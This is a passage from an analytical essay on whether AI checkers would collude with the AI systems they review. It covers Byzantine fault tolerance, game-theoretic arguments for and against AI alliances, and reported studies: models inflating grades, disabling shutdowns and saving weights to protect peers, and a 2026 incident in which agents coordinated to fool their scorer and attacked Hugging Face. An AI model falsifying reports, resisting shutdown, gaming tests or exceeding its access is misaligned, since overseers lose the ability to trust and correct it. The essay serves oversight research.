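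A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, and each then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant hears the true order twice, from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, so he follows it whatever the traitor says. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and truthfully pass on what he told them, so they all hear the same three orders and reach the same decision.

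In general, *n* generals can withstand *f* traitors only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. Suppose, for example, that a plan let six generals withstand two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the part of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control two of the six, so the plan would let three generals withstand a traitor. That is impossible, so no such plan exists. Lamport later recalled that before *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), people generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor.

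The bound already allows for collusion, because the traitors may do anything, including follow a common plan. This makes it attractive for AI, and *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes applying it to AI components that misbehave or are malicious. The worker would take the commander's place. A hostile worker might show clean code to one checker and flawed code to another, but with enough honest checkers, the honest ones would at least agree on what they had been shown.

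Other arrangements need fewer members. Lamport and colleagues show that if generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, the loyal ones can reach agreement however many traitors there are, because a commander who signs two contradictory orders exposes himself. If an engineer hears from every checker directly, the checkers don't need to agree among themselves. She can take a majority vote, which will be correct despite *f* liars if there are at least 2*f* + 1 checkers and the honest ones are right. Or she can investigate whenever any checker objects. One honest and competent checker is then enough, although a hostile one could waste her time with false alarms.

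However, honest checkers can share blind spots. If four of them overlook the same flaw, they will agree that the code is clean even though each followed the procedure correctly.

All these rules also need a limit on the number of traitors, and copies of one model can exceed any limit. A hundred separate members could withstand 33 traitors. If the hundred are copies of a hostile model, all of them may be traitors, and another hundred copies would add a hundred more. The limit can still help when something goes wrong with one copy alone, for example because an outsider has slipped instructions into the text it is reading. Against hostility that comes from training, safety depends on how many models with separate aims the engineer has and whether those models would side with each other.

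### Shared error or collusion

A checker that passes a planted flaw may have overlooked it, kept quiet about it, or noticed it and decided it didn't matter. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on plausible but incorrect changes to software. In one setting, the reviewer accepted 28 wrong changes, and in 16 of those reviews it had described the defect. These 16 cases are poor evidence of collusion because the reviewer didn't hide the defect, but they do show that a checker can notice a flaw and still approve the change. For the other 12, the reviews alone can't establish whether the reviewer noticed the defect.

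The cause of a shared error can be hard to establish even when collusion is not a possible explanation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of AI judge made many of the same mistakes when scoring work against written criteria. The possible causes included reading the criteria too literally, similar training and a reluctance to award top marks, but the researchers could not distinguish between these with their data.

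The favouritism that Kim et al. and Goel et al. measured poses the same problem. Ordinary judges with no stake in the outcome are already lenient towards models like themselves, so an engineer who finds this leniency in a checker can't conclude from it alone that the checker is colluding.

The engineer can estimate *r* by testing the checkers on known flaws, but colluding checkers that recognise the test can catch those flaws and still pass the ones they have agreed to let through. Even with honest checkers, *r* is hard to estimate when joint misses must be very rare. If each checker misses one flaw in a thousand and their misses are independent, both will miss the same flaw about once in a million. Ruling out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence would take about three million tests with no joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical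 Software Reliability*, argued that for software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

A planted flaw that is discovered later does give the engineer some evidence about whether the checkers colluded. If she had put the chance of collusion at 1 in 1,000, and two checkers with *p* = 0.1 both passed the flaw, her new estimate depends on how correlated she thinks their errors are. If she believes the errors are independent, a joint miss is a hundred times more likely under collusion, and her estimate should rise to about 9 percent. If she knows that *r* is 0.5, it should rise to only about 1.8 percent, because honest checkers would miss the same flaw fairly often. More flaws of the same kind would add little evidence, since one shared blind spot would let all of them through.

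## Whether AIs with different goals would side with each other against humans

The engineer's figure of 1 in 1,000 was only a guess at how likely her checkers were to collude. To improve on it, she would need to know whether they have a motive to collude. Copies of a hostile model do, because they share its goals. So she might buy the worker and the checker from different companies, hoping that even if both were hostile, they would have different goals. People who have thought about this disagree sharply over how much that would protect her.

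### Paperclips and staples

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, contains the best-known argument that AIs with different goals would side with each other against humans, at least if they were very capable. In item 34, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity, and predicts that they will cooperate with each other but not with humans.

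Yudkowsky argues that AIs could cooperate against humans without liking each other or wanting the same things. If humans control resources that all twenty AIs want, the AIs can do better by taking those resources together than by informing on one another to please the humans. Each AI still has to trust the others to keep their side of the deal. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to manage this by working out how the others reason and cooperating with those likely enough to cooperate in return. Humans can't join such a deal because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't tell which of its promises it will keep.

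In item 35, Yudkowsky applies the argument to a worker and a checker. The worker designs molecular machinery and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the checker secretly wants paperclips. The worker doesn't know the checker's goal, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify the commitment, it does better by approving the design than by reporting it. Yudkowsky adds that a human-level intelligence couldn't verify such a commitment. For readers who find this too exotic, he offers a version in which the worker hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, and a superhuman checker can see that this new AI would divide the universe between the worker and the checker.

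Yudkowsky argues that if humans could also learn to verify AIs' commitments, they wouldn't need one AI to watch another. They could bargain with a single AI, or build one they knew would cooperate.

### What it would take to refute "always"

In 2022 Drexler posted an updated version of his case that collusion is avoidable, and Yudkowsky replied in the comments. *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* preserves Drexler's side of the exchange. Drexler did not accept that Yudkowsky had given any argument against his proposal. He wrote that researchers were dismissing a promising approach because they assumed AIs would collude, and that they needed "something like a theorem" to justify this. He cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had also observed that worries about collusion led people to reject otherwise promising ideas, and had asked for the assumptions behind those worries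 to be made explicit.

Drexler's demand is based on the fact that a single arrangement in which capable AIs don't collude would refute the claim that they always do. An opponent therefore can't answer him by describing an arrangement that fails, such as a worker and checker that are copies of each other. Drexler also lists six conditions that make collusion harder, including large numbers of AIs and differences between them.

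Yudkowsky replied that nobody should expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences contains one that would betray the rest, but said that almost any coherent mind is possible, even a superintelligence that firmly believes 222 + 222 = 555. He said the harder question is which minds developers can produce by training. He also accepted that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked how anyone could use them to stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using them to plan, design and test defences before the stronger AIs arrived.

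Adam Jermyn, another participant, thought Drexler had set an unhelpful standard, because people choosing which approaches to pursue need to know how likely each is to work. Jermyn considered collusion between copies reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler agreed that copies need careful handling, and said that for some purposes a designer must count several copies as a single source of information.

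Drexler is logically right that AIs would not inevitably collude, and his opponents overstated their case by saying they would. But knowing that some pair of AIs would not collude is little help to an engineer working with two particular models. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't settle her case either, because he limits it to AIs far more capable than people.

It also depends on the AIs having wide aims. A checker that wants only a good mark for today's review would not value half the universe. Drexler doubted that capable systems need wider aims, and pointed out that language models acquire rich knowledge of the world from a simple prediction task. That is less reassuring now than it was in 2022, because developers also train models to complete long tasks, and some of these models pursue a task very stubbornly, as Mythos 5 did. Still, pursuing an assigned task stubbornly is very different from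 wanting staples everywhere.

Yudkowsky had another objection to having AIs watch each other, which would apply even if they never cooperated. An AI can design molecular machinery without thinking about minds, but AIs that look for each other's deceptions have to think about deception constantly, and he would prefer not to build experts in it. This objection applies to a checker that looks for deliberately hidden flaws, but not to one that looks only for misread dates.

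### The constant-sum dispute

Another commenter disputed the claim that the AIs would gain by cooperating. The commenter argued that if two AIs have unrelated long-term goals and each wants to rebuild the universe its own way, whatever one gains, the other loses. The game is then zero-sum, and the AIs have no more reason to ally with each other than with humans. A participant called TekhneMakre disagreed, and Yudkowsky endorsed the replies.

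A game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* notes that a game with a constant total of 1 is mathematically equivalent to a zero-sum game. One can simply subtract a half from each of the two players' payoffs. TekhneMakre's objection was that the total for the two AIs isn't constant, because both can lose:

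| Outcome | AI 1 | AI 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI 2 gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither does, for example because humans shut both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two AIs with different goals could defeat the humans together and then toss a coin for control of the universe. If each values winning at 1 and any other outcome at 0, the toss is worth 0.5 to each, while letting the humans shut them both down is worth 0, so they should cooperate. The game would be zero-sum only if each AI disliked its rival's success as much as it valued its own. AI 1 would then get 1 for winning, −1 if AI 2 won and 0 if neither did. The coin toss would also be worth 0, so AI 1 would be indifferent between the toss and a shutdown.

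The AIs may not need the coin. If each AI values each extra share of the universe less than the one before, both would rather split the universe than fight over it. For example, if a share *s* is worth √*s* to an AI, half the universe for certain is worth about 0.71 to it, while a coin toss for all of it is worth only 0.5.

The other commenter answered that the table leaves out the humans, who are players too. If someone always ends up with everything, the three players' payoffs do add up to 1, but two of them can still ally against the third. Suppose any two can defeat the third and divide everything. The AIs might agree to take half each. The humans could then offer AI 1 a share of 0.6 to change sides, and AI 2 could offer it 0.7 to change back. Whatever the split, the player left out can offer one of the others more and still gain, so no alliance is stable on payoffs alone.

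TekhneMakre was therefore right that two AIs with unrelated goals usually have something to gain from each other, and the other commenter was right that their goals don't make them natural allies against humans. Alliances form between whichever players can make each other credible offers. The commenter may well also be right that a victorious pair of AIs would eventually turn on each other, but a worker and a checker need to stay allied only long enough to get one flaw into the product.

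Yudkowsky agreed that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might have reason to betray each other, but thought that building them would take far more control over AIs' goals than anyone has. The commenter replied that reversing a goal is mathematically easy because it only takes a minus sign. A developer can reverse the score used in training this way, but as Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, training a model on an exact score doesn't make it pursue that score in new situations. Two models trained on opposite scores may therefore end up with goals that are different but not opposite.

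The same commenter more hopefully suggested that if some of the AIs are partly aligned with humans, their shared regard for humans gives them a reason to band together, as democracies did in the Second World War. The hostile AIs would form only an alliance of convenience. Another participant objected that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, had done much to win that war in Europe. The suggestion also assumes that each AI is misaligned in its own way, so that the errors cancel out. Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes when they answer questions. That doesn't prove that their aims go wrong in the same way, but it gives some reason to doubt the assumption.

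### A tribe and two colonial powers

If alliances go to whoever can make believable offers, it matters how easily the parties can talk to each other. Thane Ruthenis's *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) builds on this with an analogy. Two rival industrial nations both want the land of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe tries to play the nations off against each other by offering to help one trap the other in return for protection. But the nations' envoys meet far more often with each other than with the tribe, and they understand each other's hints. Both nations soon know about the scheme and use it as a bargaining chip in other negotiations. The rival makes a better offer than the tribe's, and the two nations divide the land between them, though they still hate each other.

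Ruthenis thinks the powerful side with each other against the weak wherever they can negotiate faster and more precisely with each other than with the weak. One reader objected that colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that peoples who chose their allies well sometimes did better. The reader thought the Cherokee had fared much better than the Pequot, for example. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had ended up better off by playing both sides.

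The comparison fits a world where many AIs deal freely with each other better than it fits code review. The tribe can't stop the envoys from meeting, but the engineer decides what the worker and the checker can send each other. She can limit them to the code and a list of flaws, although they might still hide messages in either.

Ruthenis also explains how AIs might ally without exchanging messages. Better reasoners make fewer idiosyncratic errors, Ruthenis argues, so AIs should come to reason alike as they improve. Each could then predict the others by examining its own thinking, much as two old friends questioned separately might invent the same alibi. Humanity, in this comparison, is a third suspect who knows them less well and would give a story that didn't match. The argument applies Hofstadter's superrationality to AIs that need not be copies of each other.

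Ruthenis gives too little support for the step from reasoning alike to acting alike. Two excellent chess players will agree about most positions, but each still wants to win. If several deals would benefit both AIs, good reasoning may not tell them which one the other has in mind. The mistakes of capable models are more alike than those of weaker ones, which fits the prediction loosely, but no one has shown that capable models converge on how they would treat an ally.

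### Staying silent or reporting

A simple game separates the things this dispute turns on. Suppose *N* AIs all know about a plan against their overseers, and each either stays silent or reports it. If all of them stay silent, the plan succeeds and each gets *V*. If anyone reports, the plan fails and the silent ones get nothing. An AI that reports gets a reward *R* from the humans, whatever the others do. (How people could pay an AI is a separate problem.)

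Suppose each AI thinks that every other AI will stay silent with probability *q*, independently of the rest. All *N* − 1 others then stay silent with probability *q*^(*N*−1), so staying silent pays better than reporting when

*q*^(*N*−1) · *V* > *R*.

With twenty AIs and *q* = 0.95, the chance that the other nineteen all stay silent is only about 38 percent, so *V* must be more than about 2.7 times *R*. The table shows how many times larger than *R* the prize *V* has to be in other cases:

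| Chance that each other AI stays silent | 2 AIs | 20 AIs | 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 2.7 | 160 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 69 | 3.9 billion |

The arithmetic supports Drexler's claim that large numbers hinder collusion. This gives almost no protection in a design with one worker and one checker, because each needs only one other AI to cooperate. One commenter had reached the same view without the arithmetic, accepting Drexler's argument for large groups but agreeing with Yudkowsky about designs with only two AIs.

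If *V* is larger than *R*, the game has two stable outcomes: all the AIs stay silent, or all of them report. An AI does best by staying silent if everyone else does, and by reporting if anyone else reports, so its choice depends on what it expects of the others. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein cites an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty faces a man with six bullets. The mob would easily win if it charged together, but the man can hold it off if its members can't coordinate.

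Punishment makes silence even riskier. A commenter on Drexler's essay argued that an AI caught deceiving people would lose everything, because people would stop using it. If each silent AI loses an amount equal to *R* when another reports, then with twenty AIs the prize must exceed about 4.3*R* at *q* = 0.95, and about 138*R* at *q* = 0.8, for silence to be the better choice.

The case for collusion is stronger if the prize is enormous. With twenty AIs and no punishment, a prize of 10*R* requires each AI to be at least 89 percent confident in each of the others. A prize of 1,000*R* requires 70 percent confidence, and a prize of a million times *R* only 48 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect stakes of this kind. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, they compare humans overseeing capable AIs to a few children who govern a city of feuding sociopaths and keep a treasure chest to reward informers.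 The arrangement lasts until the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves. In the game's terms, the prize *V* then includes the reward *R*, so humans can no longer offer an informer more than the AI would gain if the plan succeeded.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that if the children are using the sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever, the sociopaths have the most reason to unite just before it is finished. The ritual stands for asking hostile AIs to help build a superintelligence that is loyal to humans. They may be right about such a project, but little of their argument applies to an online shop. A worker and checker reviewing refund code aren't deciding who controls the universe, and a modest reward might be worth more to them than anything they could gain from the flaw.

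Collusion can also be worthwhile if the AIs do not decide independently. If twenty copies are certain to decide alike, and each knows it, either all stay silent or all report, so silence is the better choice whenever *V* exceeds *R*. Suppose instead that there is only a 30 percent chance that all twenty will decide alike, and that otherwise each of the others stays silent with probability 0.8. An AI that stays silent can then expect the rest to join it about 31 percent of the time, instead of 1.4 percent. The prize needed to make silence worthwhile falls from 69*R* to about 3.2*R*, so the nineteen extra AIs add little protection if they are likely to decide alike.

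However, copies don't always decide alike. They respond identically to identical inputs, but a worker and a checker receive different instructions and information. A copy also has to recognise that its choice is tied to the others' and act on that, which it might not do even if their choices are tied.

### Programs that can read each other

In the silence game, an AI has to guess what the others will do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz examined a case where players can read each other's code, so they don't have to guess. He called the result program equilibrium.

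Two AIs that have agreed to help each other, and will meet only once, can face a prisoner's dilemma. In one example, each gets 3 points if both keep the agreement and 1 point if both break it. If only one breaks it, that one gets 5 points and the other gets 0. Each AI does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will break it.

Each player could instead submit a program that reads the other's program before it moves. One such program keeps the agreement if the two texts are identical and breaks it otherwise. When both players submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. A player who tries to cheat has to submit a different program, so the other program breaks the agreement and the cheater gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, and they cooperate even without past or future dealings.

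Comparing program texts is fragile, since one extra space would prevent cooperation. In 2014 a group that included Yudkowsky and Christiano described programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code is quite different. This is close to what Yudkowsky has in mind for the paperclip and staple AIs. But two programs that always break the agreement are also in equilibrium, so the ability to read code makes an alliance possible but not certain.

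Today's models are far from this position. A worker and a checker normally see each other's output but not each other's weights. Even with the weights, they would face the same difficulty as human researchers, who can't read a model's aims from them. Each would also have to confirm which weights and instructions the other was running on, and that the developer wouldn't retrain the other before it kept its promise. Models also don't choose their own programs, as Tennenholtz's players do, because their developers choose how to train them.

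An AI that could rewrite itself or design its own successor would be much closer to making agreements that don't depend on trust. Ruthenis suggests that superintelligences might jointly build a new AI whose values were a weighted mix of their own, and give it all their resources. Each could inspect the new AI before agreeing, and after that none would have to rely on another's promise.

Copies are the exception among current models. A model that knows its checker is a copy knows that their weights match, so it has much of the information that Tennenholtz's program gets by reading code. The two copies still aren't quite the same program, because their instructions differ, and the model may be wrong about who is checking it. An engineer can remove this advantage by using a different model as the checker.

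### Why humans may be poor partners in a bargain

Humans could also try to join the bargaining by offering a hostile AI something it wants. Goldstein examines when this would work, using a standard model of why wars happen. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. Fighting destroys part of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If the odds are even and fighting destroys a fifth of the pot, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. An equal split would give each side 0.5, so they should make a deal. In this model, wars start because the sides disagree about their chances of winning or don't trust each other to keep a deal.

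Goldstein expects both problems to be severe between humans and AIs. An AI's abilities are hard to measure, and there has been no war between humans and AIs to learn from. Humans may also be overconfident. Suppose the two sides are dividing a pot of 1. If humans are sure they would win, they expect 0.8 from fighting, while an AI that thinks the odds are even expects 0.4. No deal can satisfy both, because together they want 1.2.

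Trust is difficult because AIs keep improving. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of winning a war today, which makes war worth 0.24 to it, and it accepts a share of 0.3. If its chance later rises to 80 percent, war becomes worth 0.64, and the AI has a strong reason to reopen the deal. Humans who foresee this may decide to fight while the odds favour them, and an AI that foresees their decision may strike first. Some of the most obvious bargaining terms make this worse. For example, an AI that accepts an off-switch loses power, so it may be unable to enforce what it was promised in return.

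Goldstein adds that enemies often limit a war by settling on boundaries that both recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. These boundaries work because each side has something similar to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so humans would have no obvious way to reciprocate if it held back.

Goldstein's model applies to AIs roughly as powerful as humanity, and he says it doesn't apply to much stronger ones, which would have little to lose by fighting. It doesn't describe a present-day worker and checker either, but the engineer would face smaller versions of the same problems if she offered her checker a reward for reporting. She may not know the checker's goals, and it may not believe she will deliver the reward.

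Hostile AIs would also have to overcome these problems to cooperate with each other, though Yudkowsky's picture of twenty cooperating superintelligences makes this look easy. Two models from different companies may misjudge each other's abilities, and either company may upgrade its model halfway through the deal. Goldstein recommends building AIs with a wide range of designs to make it harder for them to coordinate. Two copies of one model avoid most of these problems because they are equally capable, analyse evidence in the same way, and both see an equal split as the obvious choice.

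## Whether current models cover for each other

Game theory predicts what AIs would do if each worked out its own interests, but today's models may not reason that way. In 2026, several groups of researchers put a model in a position to cover for another and counted how often it did. In July of that year, a much larger, unplanned case involved more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents.

### Grading a colleague that may be shut down

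Peer-preservation means a model acts against its instructions to keep another model from being shut down. Yujin Potter and colleagues studied it in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7).

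Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its task was ordinary office work, but doing the work honestly would put an end to a second agent. The supplement to the group's follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes six scenarios, two of which concern files on a server and share the last row here:

| Task | Result of honest work | What counted as protection |
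|---|---|---|
| Write a financial report and grade the other agent from A to C | A grade of C, which triggers a shutdown | A better grade |
| Score 20 of the other agent's answers | A score below the pass mark, which triggers a shutdown | A score high enough to pass |
| The same, with access to the shutdown settings | The same | Turning the shutdown off |
| The same, with or without notice that people are watching | The model has to shut the other agent down itself | More leniency when it believes nobody is watching |
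| Move or delete files on a server that is about to close | The other agent's weights are lost | Saving the weights on another server |

Nobody told the model to protect the other agent. It knew about that agent only from a stored memory of earlier trust games unrelated to the task. The memory included a trust score, which was 9.5 out of 10 in the version where the two agents had cooperated well, 5.2 where their record was mixed, and 2.1 where it was poor.

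All eight models protected the other agent in some way, even when they recognised it as uncooperative. They protected a cooperative agent more often, at rates of up to 99 percent in some conditions. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, a *Fortune* article about an earlier version of the study with seven of the models, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a cooperative colleague in 99.7 percent of runs. The Lifeboat Foundation's short summary, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gives a figure of 15 percent for an uncooperative one. Gemini 3 Pro saved a colleague's weights in up to 97 percent of runs and was the only model that Kahn describes as showing all four kinds of misbehaviour. It also disabled its own shutdown in 31 percent of runs when it had a colleague, compared with 1 percent when it did not.

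Most of these figures are maximums, from the scenario and relationship in which a model misbehaved most. They don't mean that Gemini 3 Pro would protect another model 97 percent of the time in general.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, often refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its colleague deserved an appeal. This still resists the engineer's decision, but she would much prefer it to a falsified score, because she would know that the checker had not done its job.

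The grading scenarios resemble the engineer's worst case, since a model acting as checker gives a false report about a worker. But they don't quite show collusion, because the worker neither asks for help nor offers any in return. Hiding poor work is also less serious than hiding an attack. The scenarios do show that a checker may falsify its report without being offered anything, a possibility that the game of silence and reporting leaves out.

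Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that "we actually do not really know what is the reason why" the models do this. The paper's possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training text, safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve other models. Song thought the practical consequences were the same whatever the reason, and that people need to monitor models' reasoning as well as their behaviour.

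According to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers had found that models rarely schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was. Song said that her team's prompts didn't do this. They did tell the models that they needed no permission and would have no chance to ask questions, so a model with doubts about a shutdown could only refuse or act on its own. Models may also have saved files of weights partly because the files looked valuable. But they more often saved the weights of models that had cooperated in a trust game, and cooperation doesn't change a file's value.

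### Protecting people as well

In September 2026, a separate group repeated the experiments with five of the eight models. The group reproduced the main result in most scenarios, with models protecting a colleague more when they had a better history with it. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

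The number of runs affects how much results can differ by chance, and the replication reports it inconsistently. Its text gives 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, but its table of settings gives 100 and assigns 50 to the original study. The table's columns are probably swapped, because *When AI Models Quietly Protect Each Other From Shutdown* (2026), a podcast about the original, reports roughly 100 runs per condition for that study. If a model's true rate is 50 percent, and one group runs it 100 times and the other 50, their results would differ by more than 17 points only about one time in twenty. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a difference of over 20 points, although one or two differences that large would not be surprising across this many comparisons.

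The more likely explanation is that the model itself had changed. When Potter's group reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged set-up, they no longer got the published figures either. Google runs the model on its own servers and can alter it without notice, so an engineer who measured her checker's honesty might be relying on a different model a few months later.

The replication also tested whether models protect AIs in particular. In tests of four models, the researchers replaced the second agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and kept the shared history the same. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, with no significant difference. They had noticed the change, since their reports nearly always made clear that they were grading a person.

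This seriously weakens the idea that AIs favour their own kind. Inflating scores for an AI and a clerk alike looks more like general leniency, which fits the explanation about too broad an idea of harm better than it fits loyalty among machines. But with 50 runs per condition, the test could miss a modest preference for AIs. Testing the two cases separately also doesn't show which side a model would take if helping one meant hurting the other. Potter and colleagues have since built scenarios that force this choice, in which saving the AI comes at the expense of a human it trusts.

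The engineer has less reason to fear that her checker belongs to a faction, but she still can't rely on its report. A soft-hearted checker is unreliable whenever it believes that its report will seriously harm somebody. In code review, a flagged line normally leads to a correction, not a shutdown, so compassion may rarely affect the report. It would if the developer had announced that it would withdraw any model caught planting a flaw, and withdrawal is the response that best limits the risk from a hostile worker.

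More capable models may be less inclined to protect other models. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), protection generally declined with size, though not steadily. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. In 99 percent of the runs where Kimi K2.5 protected a colleague, a language model classified Kimi's chain of thought as containing both an acknowledgment that the action conflicted with its instructions and a reason for going ahead.

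The researchers also followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The sum of its rates for the four kinds of misbehaviour changed little, from 16.3 to 17.5 to 15.1. But saving weights fell from 9.1 percent to 2.8 percent, while leniency that depended on being unobserved rose from 0.7 percent to 5.0 percent. One small model is weak evidence, but if the same thing happened in larger models, a developer who tested only for stolen weights would conclude that training had mostly solved the problem.

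### A private channel for two

In all these experiments, only one agent could act. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when two agents can talk privately. In one task, several agents play software engineers and divide up a list of jobs. Each knows which jobs suit its skills, and all are told to get the best result for the team. Normally they discuss the work on a channel that all of them can read. The researchers gave two agents, chosen at random, a private channel with no hint about how to use it.

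If the pair uses the channel to favour itself at the team's expense, Nakamura and colleagues call this unprompted collusion. They looked for it in two ways. A language model read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. The researchers also calculated how well the pair did from its actions alone. An agent's regret is the reward it could have had by making its best choice, given what the others chose, minus the reward it got. The pair's advantage is then

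advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair.

If the others fall 3 points short of their best on average and the pair falls 1 point short, the pair's advantage is 2.

Across 19 models, the private channel made the messages somewhat more collusive, raising their collusion score by 0.51 on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It also raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, but that interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19. The true effect could easily be zero, so there is no clear evidence that the models acted like colluders.

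The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that most models showed a propensity to collude. In the comparison of actions, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but a fair coin tossed 19 times comes up heads at least 11 times in about a third of attempts. The messages are also fairly innocuous. In one example, an agent tells the other which job it is taking, suggests that they avoid duplicating work and asks what the other will pick. On the scoring scale, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation.

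The result was clearer for GPT-4.1-mini. When the researchers extended its test from 10 runs to 50, the private channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They present this result as exploratory because they had picked the model for standing out in the first test. Kimi K2 agents instructed to favour their own pair made plans to do so but didn't carry them out, leaving better jobs for others to take.

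Larger models showed less collusion in their actions than smaller ones, which agrees with the result for the Qwen family. Neither trend is strong. If the channel had no reliable effect on actions overall, a difference between large and small models may be mostly noise.

Nakamura and colleagues list several other limitations. Most of their teams consisted of copies of one model, so the results provide little evidence about mixed teams. The researchers inferred collusion from behaviour and could not observe intent. A private channel also lets two agents exchange more information, which may well help them do better than the rest of the team even if they don't mean to cheat. The experiment couldn't fully separate this effect from the effect of secrecy.

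### Twelve hundred agents and an outside company

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI makes it hard to maintain that today's models seldom collude in earnest unless told to, though an engineer might reasonably conclude that from COLOSSEUM's evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

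OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

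The trouble started with tasks that nobody could have solved, because in an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's programs the specified weakness can't be used to break in. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across one another while doing so. Together they set out to fool the program that would score them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They believed it would check whether they had used the intended method, and they spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

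Only about 20 percent of the agents on the message board were involved in the attack until one of them confirmed that a first break-in had worked. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board in this period then quickly joined, though some perhaps only briefly. Schelling's mob behaves the same way, since a charge becomes attractive once everybody can see that others are charging. Unlike the mob, which faces a man with six bullets, these agents had nobody threatening to punish them for joining.

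The agents generally knew they were doing something they shouldn't. Wijk and colleagues found many that described the attack as outside the task, and none that decided it was allowed. One agent acknowledged this and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

To find out why the agents joined, the investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 that did so in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

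| Apparent motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts, in private data | 89 |
| Obtaining shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
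| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check this classification closely. If it is roughly right, almost every agent aimed to pass its test, and about a fifth also expressed some wish to help the others.

Elsewhere in the transcripts, the agents were more obviously helpful. They freely shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some passed on their notes when they were running out of time. They also ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own task. Some agents recruited others and pressured those that hesitated. One volunteer had promised to take part, tried to put it off, and gave in when another agent told it that the information would save hundreds.

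These sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many volunteers believed that the scoring program would disqualify them anyway, and others had little time left. One agent that gave up a large remaining budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which had invented one kind of risky experiment, called off its own because the danger to its score was too great. The agents seem to have put the group first mainly when they had little to lose, although some hesitated long enough to suggest that they thought they had something to lose.

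### Why nobody raised the alarm

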